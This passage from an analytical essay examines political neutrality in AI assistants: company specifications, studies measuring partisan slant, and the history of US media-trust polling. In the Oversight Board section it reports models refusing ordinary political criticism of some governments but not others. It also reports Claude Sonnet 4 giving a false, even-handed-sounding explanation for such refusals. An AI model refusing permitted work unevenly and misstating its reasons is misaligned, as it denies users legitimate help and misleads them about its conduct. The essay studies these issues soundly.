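AI companies wrote their rules after this argument and used its vocabulary. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude's reticence on divisive subjects does not excuse false balance, and that when the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly. OpenAI's 2025 Spec told models to weigh each perspective by the strength of its evidence. Under either document, a model should present competing views on how to address climate change, but not on what causes it.

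The specifications have a consensus region, which includes the shape of the Earth and the wrongness of slavery, and a large region of legitimate controversy. They treat deviance differently than newspapers do. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "No topic is off limits" among the 2025 Spec's rules. The exceptions are a set of boundaries that apply everywhere and mostly concern harm, such as helping extremists who promote violence. An opinion is not excluded merely because respectable people dislike it, so the man who wants to abolish private employers can get a hearing.

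A specification can't list every question, so the company writes categories and the model has to place each new question in one of them as it answers. The model can misplace a question because of the rule, the training that taught it to apply the rule, or the text it learned from first. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* doubts that the categories will work. OpenAI wants its models to give important context on controversial subjects, but the article calls it naive or disingenuous to suppose that one can choose the important context without entering the controversy. As with Lowery's pyramid, whoever answers a question about crime and immigration has to decide whether the important context is the crime rate among immigrants, the number of crimes or the history of such accusations.

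In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) tested how models sort questions. They divided questions into types that resemble Hallin's spheres and chose the kind of answer each should get. They wanted a direct answer to questions about how to vote or about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, several reasonable viewpoints on questions of political opinion, and a refusal to answer highly harmful questions. They then put thousands of prompts to models from early 2025 and had GPT-4o label the answers.

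On political opinions, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. On universal rights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. By the researchers' standard, Claude was wrong to treat a settled matter as open.

But using the Universal Declaration as the standard is itself a decision about which questions have two sides. The Declaration covers slavery and torture, but also a right to periodic holidays with pay, which American federal law does not guarantee. A model that gave an American user both sides of the paid-holiday question would be describing a real disagreement. Fisher and colleagues call their desired answers subjective, and human checkers agreed with the labels only 75% of the time on a small sample. The test is therefore better evidence that models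 differ in which questions they treat as two-sided than that any one model is wrong.

### Impossible, but a matter of degree

The same paper argues that no assistant can be fully neutral. Every treatment of a political subject takes some position, since even aiming for neutrality means treating tolerance and civility as good. The midpoint between left and right is a political position too, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can verify neutrality either, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Fisher and colleagues add technical arguments to these philosophical ones. People with opinions write and select the training data, and a model whose answers vary from run to run can be neutral on average but slanted in a particular conversation.

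Some of these arguments prove less than others. The midpoint argument applies to an assistant that recommends a moderate wage increase to everyone, but not to one that describes three positions and recommends none. The silence argument shows that an answer can have unequal effects, but such an answer can still treat both sides alike, just as a referee who applies the rules evenly will usually see the stronger team win. Fisher and colleagues grant something close to this when they allow that a limited neutrality, in the reasons one gives for a political principle, may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance.

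Their practical conclusion depends less on neutrality being impossible. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and describe eight ways to approximate it. For the question of whether to raise the minimum wage, the eight ways work roughly as follows.

| Technique | What happens to the wage question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
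| Avoidance | It states the current minimum wage | The user may be confused, or take the figure as an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all the reasonable positions | Someone must define "reasonable", and weak views can look strong |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as partial | A labelled answer can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone the same answer | The answer cannot suit a particular user's needs |
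| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own politics | It may reinforce what the user already thinks |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different assistants lean different ways | Users face contradictory answers |

Several of these kinds of neutrality conflict. The formula for uniform neutrality requires a system to give any two users approximately the same answer to a question, whatever it knows about them, whereas reflective neutrality requires the answers to differ whenever the users' politics do. A model that told everybody to oppose the increase would satisfy the formula for uniform neutrality perfectly. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this. A company's claim that its assistant is neutral therefore means little until the company specifies which kind.

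Reasonable pluralism is the closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic ask for, but it brings back the newspapers' problem of deciding which questions have two sides. John Rawls, the philosopher who coined the term, left "reasonable" deliberately vague, whereas a developer has to define it precisely enough for a grader to apply. If the definition is too broad, the assistant will present the case that vaccines cause autism beside the case that they do not, perhaps noting that nearly all scientists reject the first. Koehler's readers saw a similar note, in the form of a count, and it did not fully protect them from being misled.

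### Flyers against kings and presidents

Refusal is even-handed only if the model refuses all sides alike. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a paper from the Oversight Board, the body of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether models refuse evenly across different governments. In March 2026, researchers put seven requests to ten models from six companies. They asked for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions, and two pieces that justified or depicted violence. Each request named one of four targets, such as the head of state or the government, in one of ten places. The researchers sent each version to each model five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, and 13,524 of them produced a response.

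Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly use them. The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, so none of these laws applied to the person asking. The models still refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the first five places, compared with 14% for the other five.

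Claude Sonnet 4 made the flyer in all five attempts against President Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused all five attempts against each of Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the crown prince of Saudi Arabia. When it refused a flyer against Turkey's president, it wrote that it could not target specific world leaders and that this applied to any political figure in any country. That was untrue, as the Trump flyers show. A model's account of its own reasons is poor evidence about what caused its behaviour, as the Board points out, but a user who saw only the refusal would have thought the policy was even-handed.

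In Hallin's terms, the model treated criticism of Trump as legitimate controversy and criticism of Xi as deviance. Probably no one at Anthropic chose this boundary, which resembles one the Chinese government enforces at home. The Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training text, safety training that taught models to avoid danger, deliberate restrictions, or a mixture of these.

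Caution explains some of the pattern. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country, and someone who hands out flyers against the king in Bangkok can go to prison. But a model could warn the user of that risk and leave the decision to them. Caution also does not explain the refusals about Taiwan, whose citizens can criticise their president freely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a dangerous subject because so much of the text about it concerns China.

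Nor do the models seem to admire the governments they protect. When Llama 4 Maverick answered the question of whether to support one of the five restrictive governments or its leaders, it always said no, usually citing human rights. It nevertheless refused 30% of requests to criticise them, and none of the requests to criticise the permissive ones. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick, so a developer can evidently build a model without the double standard. (For several Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, the figures in the Board's text do not match those in its table, so comparisons among those models are best left alone.)

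On opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it gave both sides at similar length without a yes or a no. By that measure, an assistant that follows Anthropic's rules on contested questions is refusing, although Anthropic would say it is answering properly. The 14% and 34% are easier to interpret, because failing to provide a requested flyer is clearly a refusal. The researchers tested the models through interfaces for businesses, so the companies' own apps may behave differently, and newer versions may too.

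Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, regards the Board's finding as a real problem and considers the fear that companies secretly train their models to distort facts for ideological reasons more speculative. This distinction affects the question of who decides which questions have two sides. Rosen complained that journalists made political choices without admitting them, but the AI companies may not have made such a choice in this case.

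### Whose pages an assistant reads

Sigal counted the officials in newspaper stories. Officials can influence an AI assistant much earlier, through its training text. The Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes research by American academics, published in *Nature* in May 2026, on models trained on text that governments have influenced. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on how one defines democracy. ChatGPT thus treated the question as largely settled in English and open to debate in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though they expect such attempts.

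The mechanism resembles indexing, except that there is no reporter who knows, or should know, that the same line from ten officials comes from one government. A training program may count ten thousand copies of a state news agency's article as ten thousand pieces of evidence. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning researcher whom the Associated Press interviewed, suggests that developers check for such copies and test their models in several languages.

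An assistant that searches the web also draws on the pages it finds, and interested parties can write those pages to serve their own ends. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, NPR asked ChatGPT about close House races. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT drew on sites of unknown origin that imitate local newspapers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited at least one such site in 19 responses, about half of those tested.

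One question was which candidates in Michigan's 4th District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and said he had the most detailed published plan. It cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which presents itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. The *Beacon* had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

That answer could follow every rule about tone, and the plan may well have been the most detailed. The slant came from the source, as it did when the wage reporter chose to phone the restaurant owners. Ten of these sites each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race, and they were among 37 that the security firm VisionHeight had identified. NPR could not find out who runs the *Beacon*, whereas a reader in 1884 could tell whose side the Democratic paper was on.

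## How political slant in AI assistants is measured

Measuring slant requires a reference point. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used Congress as the reference point for newspapers. They searched congressional speeches from 2005 for phrases that one party used much more than the other. For example, Republicans talked about the "death tax" and Democrats about the "estate tax", though both meant the same tax on inheritances. Gentzkow and Shapiro then counted such phrases in more than 400 daily newspapers and placed each paper near the politicians whose vocabulary it shared. They found that a paper's slant followed the politics of its readers and depended little on who owned it.

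Counting partisan phrases works less well on an AI assistant than on a newspaper, because an assistant can explain why each party prefers its own phrase and then argue for one side in plain words. Researchers who test assistants therefore judge whole answers themselves or have another model judge them. They disagree about what a neutral answer is, and the definition they choose affects which assistants look slanted.

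Some tests give models the political quizzes that people take to find out where they stand. Brookings tried this on seven chatbots, and two, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly refused to answer. Such quizzes also treat the middle of their scale as neutral, but *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has argued that it is. Quiz answers do not necessarily predict other behaviour either. PulseAugur's *LLMs show centrist, status-quo bias on concrete policy votes* summarises a study in which models leaned left on abstract questionnaires but moved towards the centre on concrete Swiss policy votes.

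### Companies grading their own models

In OpenAI's October 2025 test, an answer counts as neutral if it avoids five kinds of bias OpenAI defined. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models, and said that the GPT-5 models had reduced bias by about 30%. All the models did worse on emotionally charged questions, and they showed more bias on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

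OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most conversations with ChatGPT are not about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones, or 10% if only one in a thousand were political. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

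Anthropic's test, which appeared a month later, treats a model as neutral if it helps both sides equally well. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one request asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that the law weakens it. The test also records how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports that two Claude models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

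Those scores depend partly on the grader. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as the grader, which was more lenient towards evasive answers, the results changed most for Llama 4. The pairs also reveal little about a model's default lean. A model could write equally good essays for and against the Affordable Care Act and still praise the law to a user who only asked what it does. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

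Goldfarb and colleagues object in principle to developers testing their own models, which they compare to a company auditing its own financial statements. Because Anthropic's test is public, any developer can train a model to pass it. Forum AI, where Goldfarb and colleagues work, keeps its test questions secret for that reason, but this means outsiders can't check the questions and have to trust Forum AI.

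Using another company's model as the grader would not remove the problem. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues had models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader that made these errors would overstate left-leaning slant and overlook right-leaning slant.

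### What readers see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge slant instead of using machine graders. Their paper, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), treats an answer as neutral if readers do not place it on either party's side. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers side by side, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments.

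Readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), from Westwood's Polarization Research Lab, reports that readers found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

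People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which communication researchers call the hostile media effect. This could explain why Republicans in the study saw a lean to the left, but not why many Democrats did too, since the effect should have made them quicker to notice a lean to the right. The agreement between the two groups is the study's best evidence that the answers leaned left. But an accurate answer can also look slanted if the facts favor one party, and a survey of perceptions cannot distinguish it from a biased answer.

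Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, readers judged them more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A developer could therefore reduce some of the lean with an instruction.

### Which arguments an answer includes

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* reused the same questions in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) but judged the answers by their content. The newspaper limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. On this measure, an answer is neutral if it contains both.

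ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college, taxing the wealthy more and adopting single-payer health care. Gemini included both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of its answers and only the left's in 43%, according to The Decoder. Grok took right-leaning positions more often than any other model, but it took left-leaning positions even more often. Arya, which the social media company Gab says it built on conservative principles, also made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

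The companies disputed these results. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more room for context. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. But Schaul had asked every question five times and found that the shares stayed fairly stable. Thirty words is also enough to give two sides, as this 16-word example shows: "A higher minimum wage raises pay for many workers but may put others out of work."

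A more serious problem is that this measure rewards an assistant for presenting two sides of every question. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Gemini gave arguments for and against, while no other model argued for conquest. Gemini's answer counts as the neutral one, though many people would call it false balance.

### Positions in Swedish essays

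People also use assistants to write, and Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested this use for political slant in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 propositions, most of them from popular online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a blog post. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, which made 24,717 requests for each of six models, or 148,302 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each text on a five-point scale, from wholly in favour of the proposition to wholly against it, and recorded refusals separately.

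To find a model's position on an issue, the researchers scored its neutrally framed texts from +2 (wholly in favour) to −2 (wholly against) and averaged them. On the proposition that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. It also refused three times, which does not count. Its position was therefore

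(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46.

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok's answers were also more supportive than theirs of deporting people for minor offences and sentencing teenagers to life in prison.

GPT was the most neutral model in this test. At least half of its texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 issues, compared with 43 for Gemini, 31 for Claude and 9 for Grok. The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but after a correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. "It is not possible to say that the models support any party," Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

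In the party comparison, the voting guides record each party as agreeing or disagreeing with a proposition, either somewhat (±1) or completely (±2), and never as neutral. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on every issue, which is 1 point away from a party that somewhat agreed or disagreed and 2 points away from one that did so completely. It would therefore come out nearest to the party with the fewest ±2 answers, whatever that party believed. This may account for some of GPT's closeness to the Social Democrats.

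The whole study also depends on whether Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts correctly. Bruinsma and colleagues set aside 540 texts for two people to check, but published before the check was finished.

### Journalists' standards as rules

Forum AI's neutrality flowchart is part of a larger test. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) put 3,135 political prompts to four models in May 2026, with web search available. An answer counts as neutral if it follows the rules for its type of prompt. The test also checks each factual claim and rates the cited sources.

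| Model | Neutral answers | Answers with no false claim | Direction of slanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 4.9 left for each right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 12.7 left for each right |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 91.1% | 15.5 left for each right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 4.2 right for each left |

The ratios in the last column cover only the answers that failed the neutrality test and had a clear direction, so they can make the overall slant look larger than it is. ChatGPT failed on about 25% of prompts. Even if every failure had a direction, about 24% of all its answers would lean left and 1.5% right, and the other three-quarters would be neutral by these rules.

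The accuracy column also needs care because one false claim fails a whole answer, so models that make more claims have more chances to fail. Grok made 19 checkable claims per answer and Gemini made 11. Claude's answers failed slightly less often than Grok's, although a larger share of Claude's claims were false (4.3% against 3.6%). Experts agreed much less about which claims were false than about which answers were neutral (0.39 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). Many of their disagreements were about how strictly to read a phrase such as "most states".

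Wilde and colleagues admit that reasonable people could set the boundaries differently. They describe some of the rules but keep the full flowchart private, so a developer whose model fails cannot fully check the reasoning behind the result.

### Maximum equal approval

Another view is that a neutral assistant should leave people's opinions unchanged. Hvylya describes a *Financial Times* analysis that measured how models shifted the opinions of simulated users on 61 topics. Grok nudged most users to the right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged most to the left, but all four moved users at the extremes towards the centre.

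*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that a neutral answer should win as much approval as possible from each side of a dispute, and the same amount from each. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. He argues that having no effect on users is the wrong goal. Good evidence sometimes changes people's minds, so a model trained never to change how anyone planned to vote would have to hide such evidence, argue against it or lie about it.

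Stray and colleagues later turned the idea into a formula. Let *x* be a user's question and *y* a possible answer, and let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the approval that the answer gets from the two sides. Some answers are wasteful, because another answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. Removing all the wasteful answers leaves the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*). On the frontier, the only way to please one side more is to please the other side less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

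MEA(*x*) = the *y* in *P*(*x*) that minimises |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|.

If answers can vary smoothly and some favour each side, exactly one point on the frontier has equal approval from both sides. If there were two, one would have higher approval from both sides, so the other would not be on the frontier. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers and choose the best of those.

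Stray and colleagues justify the formula on practical grounds, arguing that neutrality exists so that people on both sides can keep trusting the same source. Wire services had a similar aim when they wrote reports that newspapers of both parties would print. Stray and colleagues also appeal to John Rawls's idea that fair rules are those we would choose without knowing which side we would be on.

### Twenty issues and 7,434 people

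To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 disputes over values that closely divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control. They took almost all of their 200 questions from Reddit posts, and the wording ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models answered each question in about 150 words with minimal instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length.

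Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they rated how much they agreed with seven statements about the answer or the model, such as "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. An approval score of 0 means that everyone strongly disagreed with that statement, 0.5 is the midpoint, and 0.75 is the score if everyone simply agreed, so a score of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of people approved.

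These are the average scores for five kinds of answer.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | On the frontier of these five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |

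Grok's default answer and the balanced answer both have a gap of 0.01 between liberal and conservative approval, but both groups rated the balanced answer 0.08 higher. Grok's answer is therefore not on the frontier, which excludes any answer if both groups would be better off with another. Without this condition, an answer that both groups disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral. GPT's default is on the frontier because liberals preferred it to the balanced answer, but its gap is much larger, at 0.12. The balanced answer therefore comes closest to maximum equal approval.

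Opposite leans on different issues also cancel out in Grok's average. Its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Because a lean on abortion doesn't help a user who gets the opposite lean on deportation, Stray and colleagues calculated the result for each issue separately. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and Grok's default answer on none.

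GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all leaned liberal by default, and GPT leaned furthest. GPT also wrote the balanced answers, so its default lean did not limit what it could write. The balanced answers scored 0.08 higher than the default answers among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals.

Partisans' approval was only 0.06 lower on average when they read the balanced answer instead of one written for their own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion for conservatives and cutting police budgets for liberals. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". This participant objected to treating the issue as two-sided at all, so a more skilful summary would not have satisfied them.

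The results for single issues are less certain than the averages because each kind of answer received about 186 ratings per issue, roughly 90 from each side. Small differences on an issue could be due to chance. The participants were all Americans on a survey website, and they were younger and more often female than the public. They rated single short answers, and those ratings may not predict which assistant they would trust after months of use.

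A deeper objection is that equal treatment of unequal groups tends to preserve the existing order. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a minority as much weight as a majority, and that people often dispute which side is the powerful one. The first reply works when the weaker side is the smaller one, but some powerful groups are small, and the rule would give them extra weight too. The researchers accept that equal approval may sometimes be the wrong target.

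### Why similar tests disagree

ChatGPT's model was the least balanced and Gemini the most in *The Washington Post*'s test, but in the Swedish test by Bruinsma and colleagues, GPT was the most balanced, well ahead of Gemini. The two tests used somewhat different versions of the models. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* identifies the *Post*'s models as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the Swedish test used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and a ChatGPT model from May 2026.

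Length doesn't seem to explain the reversal. The Swedish texts could run to several hundred words, but when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used the *Post*'s instructions with a longer limit, readers still found OpenAI's models the most slanted. GPT also leaned furthest in the 150-word answers that Stray and colleagues tested. The kind of request probably matters more. A model asked whether to abolish the electoral college may take a side in its first sentence, while many of the Swedish tasks, such as writing a report or an introduction, are easier to answer with a survey of the subject. The language and country may matter as well, and none of these studies put the same model through both kinds of test.

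A Danish result fits this explanation. Researchers gave models a candidate quiz from Denmark's 2022 general election. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. The Swedish researchers, who asked models for essays and speeches, found no clear favourite.

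The same text can pass one test and fail another. For example, Bruinsma and colleagues treat a request for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as neutral. A response that gave the case for and against would score as neutral in their study, but it might fail under Forum AI's rules because the user asked for only one side.

The American tests mostly agree that assistants other than Grok lean left, but the tests are not fully independent. The *Post* used the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and Stray and colleagues partly followed that study's list of topics. Hall also co-wrote *NewsBench*. Still, members of the public, a reporter and a grader calibrated on experts' judgements all found the lean, so one faulty method is unlikely to explain it.

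### Accuracy and the moving middle

An answer can please both sides and still be wrong. *NewsBench*, the only one of these tests to score neutrality and accuracy separately, found that the more neutral assistants were not necessarily the more accurate ones. ChatGPT gave by far the fewest answers containing a false claim but ranked third of four on neutrality. Claude did well on neutrality, but about two in five of its answers contained a false claim.

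Stray and colleagues expect maximum equal approval to encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They have not tested this, and it could work only for errors that somebody notices. Participants had about three minutes for each issue, including reading the answer, rating it and writing a comment. If a balanced answer on the minimum wage had misstated how many people earn it, most readers on both sides would have had no reason to suspect the figure.

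Approval also depends on whose opinions count. Stray and colleagues suggest that future tests could choose the sides by the size of the groups that hold them. If a test included *k* sides, any like-minded group that made up at least 1/*k* of the population would be sure of fair representation, so with four sides, a quarter of the population would be enough. A view would qualify because enough people held it, whether or not the evidence supported it, and could lose its place if they changed their minds.

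The results of tests that compare models with political parties also depend on where those parties stand. Bruinsma and colleagues report that in a similar American study, all the models stood closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, whereas in Sweden most of them were near the middle. The same views can place a model on the left in America and in the centre in Sweden, because Swedish parties stand further left on matters such as taxes and welfare. Similarly, if both American parties moved to the right over the next decade, an assistant that kept giving the same answers would appear to move to the left.

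## How trust in the press rose and fell

Stray and colleagues defend neutral answers by arguing that they let people on both sides keep trusting the same source. American journalists have worked under a rule of neutrality for about a century, and for roughly half that time pollsters have asked whether the public trusts them.

The longest series on trust comes from the polling company Gallup, which asks how much "trust and confidence" people have in the mass media, such as newspapers, television and radio, to report the news "fully, accurately, and fairly". The headline figure is the share who answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount" rather than "not very much" or "none at all". In the full record (Gallup, 2024), that share was 68% in 1972, 69% in 1974 and 72% in 1976. Gallup did not ask again until 1997, when it was 53%. It stayed just above half until 2003, dropped to 44% in 2004 and had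 fallen to 32% by 2016. In September 2025 it reached 28%, the first reading below 30%, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* (2025).

The most extreme answer grew fastest. In 1972, 6% of Americans had no trust at all in the media, compared with 36% in 2024.

### The rise in 2026

Trust rose to 33% in September 2026. Gallup's *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the rise mainly to a sharp increase among Republicans. The figures by party come from *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) and Gallup's 2025 report.

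| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 28% | 33% |
| Republicans | 8% | 22% |
| Independents | 27% | 31% |
| Democrats | 51% | 50% |

Republicans made up about 29% of Gallup's weighted sample in 2024. If their share was similar in 2026, the 14-point rise in their trust accounted for about four points of the five-point national rise.

Each poll surveyed about 1,000 people and had a margin of error of four points, so a five-point rise could be chance. But Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026), based on a survey of 5,193 people in the same month, also reports a rise. In that survey, 62% had at least some trust in information from national news organisations, up from 56% a year earlier. The rise was six points among Republicans and four among Democrats, counting independents who lean towards each party. Pew's results therefore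 support the finding that trust rose, but not that Republicans account for nearly all of the rise.

The cause of the rise is unclear. Having a Republican president can't be the whole explanation, because President Trump was already in office when Republicans' trust fell to 8%. A general recovery of faith in institutions doesn't fit well either, because AP-NORC (2026) found that trust in federal information about inflation and the cost of living had dropped from 26% to 18% in two years. The rise may not last, since media trust also rose from 32% in 2016 to 45% in 2018 and then fell to 34% by 2022.

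Pew's 62% is nearly twice Gallup's 33%, mostly because the questions differ. Pew counts people who have "some" trust in the information they get from national news organisations, while Gallup asks whether "the mass media" report fully, accurately and fairly. Pew's figure for local news is higher, at 75%. In Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fall, Rise, and Fall of Media Trust* (2019), Schudson quotes Tom Rosenstiel, then head of the American Press Institute, as saying that many people see "the media" as bad and "my media" as fairly good. No single number therefore measures how much Americans trust the press, and a change in the answers to one fixed question is better evidence.

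### Before Gallup asked

George Gallup founded his polling institute in 1935. No comparable polls exist for the earlier decades when newspapers broke with political parties and journalists adopted the objectivity norm, so nobody measured whether trust rose. Anyone who credits objectivity with a rise in trust is inferring it from the high figures that came later.

We don't know that trust was low in 1884. Schudson (2022), in *What Does “Trust in the Media” Mean?*, imagines asking a reader of the party press whether he trusts the newspaper. The reader would say that he was comfortable with his own paper and naturally did not trust the other side's. A poll that averaged such answers might have shown fairly high trust, but it would have measured party loyalty as much as confidence in reporting.

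The earliest useful surveys date from the 1950s. The political scientist Jonathan Ladd collected several in *Why Americans Hate the Media and How It Matters* (2012). In 1956, 66% of Americans surveyed by the American National Election Study said newspapers were fair, and 27% said they were unfair. In two polls in 1964, 71% and 61% said network television news was fair. The questions differ from Gallup's, but the answers suggest that the high trust of the 1970s went back at least to the mid-1950s.

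Other evidence for a golden age is weaker. People often remember the CBS anchor Walter Cronkite as the most trusted man in America. Schudson traces this to a 1972 poll about politicians that included Cronkite as a standard of comparison. He got 73%, while "average senator" got 67%. Two years later, another poll found him less popular than three rival newsreaders. Some people were also hostile to the press in the 1950s, when reporters received the abusive letters described in Scientific American's *Before Trump, before Agnew, Hate Mail Reveals Long-Simmering Hostility to Journalists*.

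Ladd regards the trusted press of the mid-twentieth century as a historical anomaly with two causes. News organisations had little competition, so journalists could enforce a norm of objectivity without losing their audience to livelier outlets. The parties were also less polarised, so politicians had less reason to attack the press. On this account, objectivity contributed to trust, but only while limited competition allowed journalists to maintain it.

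### Confidence in other institutions

Americans have lost confidence in most of their institutions since the 1970s, and Schudson treats the fall in media trust as part of that decline. Ladd disagrees. *Why Don't People Trust the Media Anymore?* (Ladd 2012) compares confidence in the press with average confidence in the other institutions covered by the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey. Between 1973 and 2010, confidence in the press fell notably more.

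Gallup measured trust in the media and in the branches of the federal government on the same four-point scale, so we can compare them to look more closely at when trust fell. The table gives the share of respondents with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in each.

| | 1972 | 1974 | 1976 | 1997 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass media | 68% | 69% | 72% | 53% | 51% | 31% |
| President and executive branch | 73% | 40% | 58% | 62% | 65% | 40% |
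| Congress | 71% | 68% | 61% | 54% | 68% | 34% |
| Supreme Court and judiciary | 66% | 71% | 63% | 71% | 75% | 48% |

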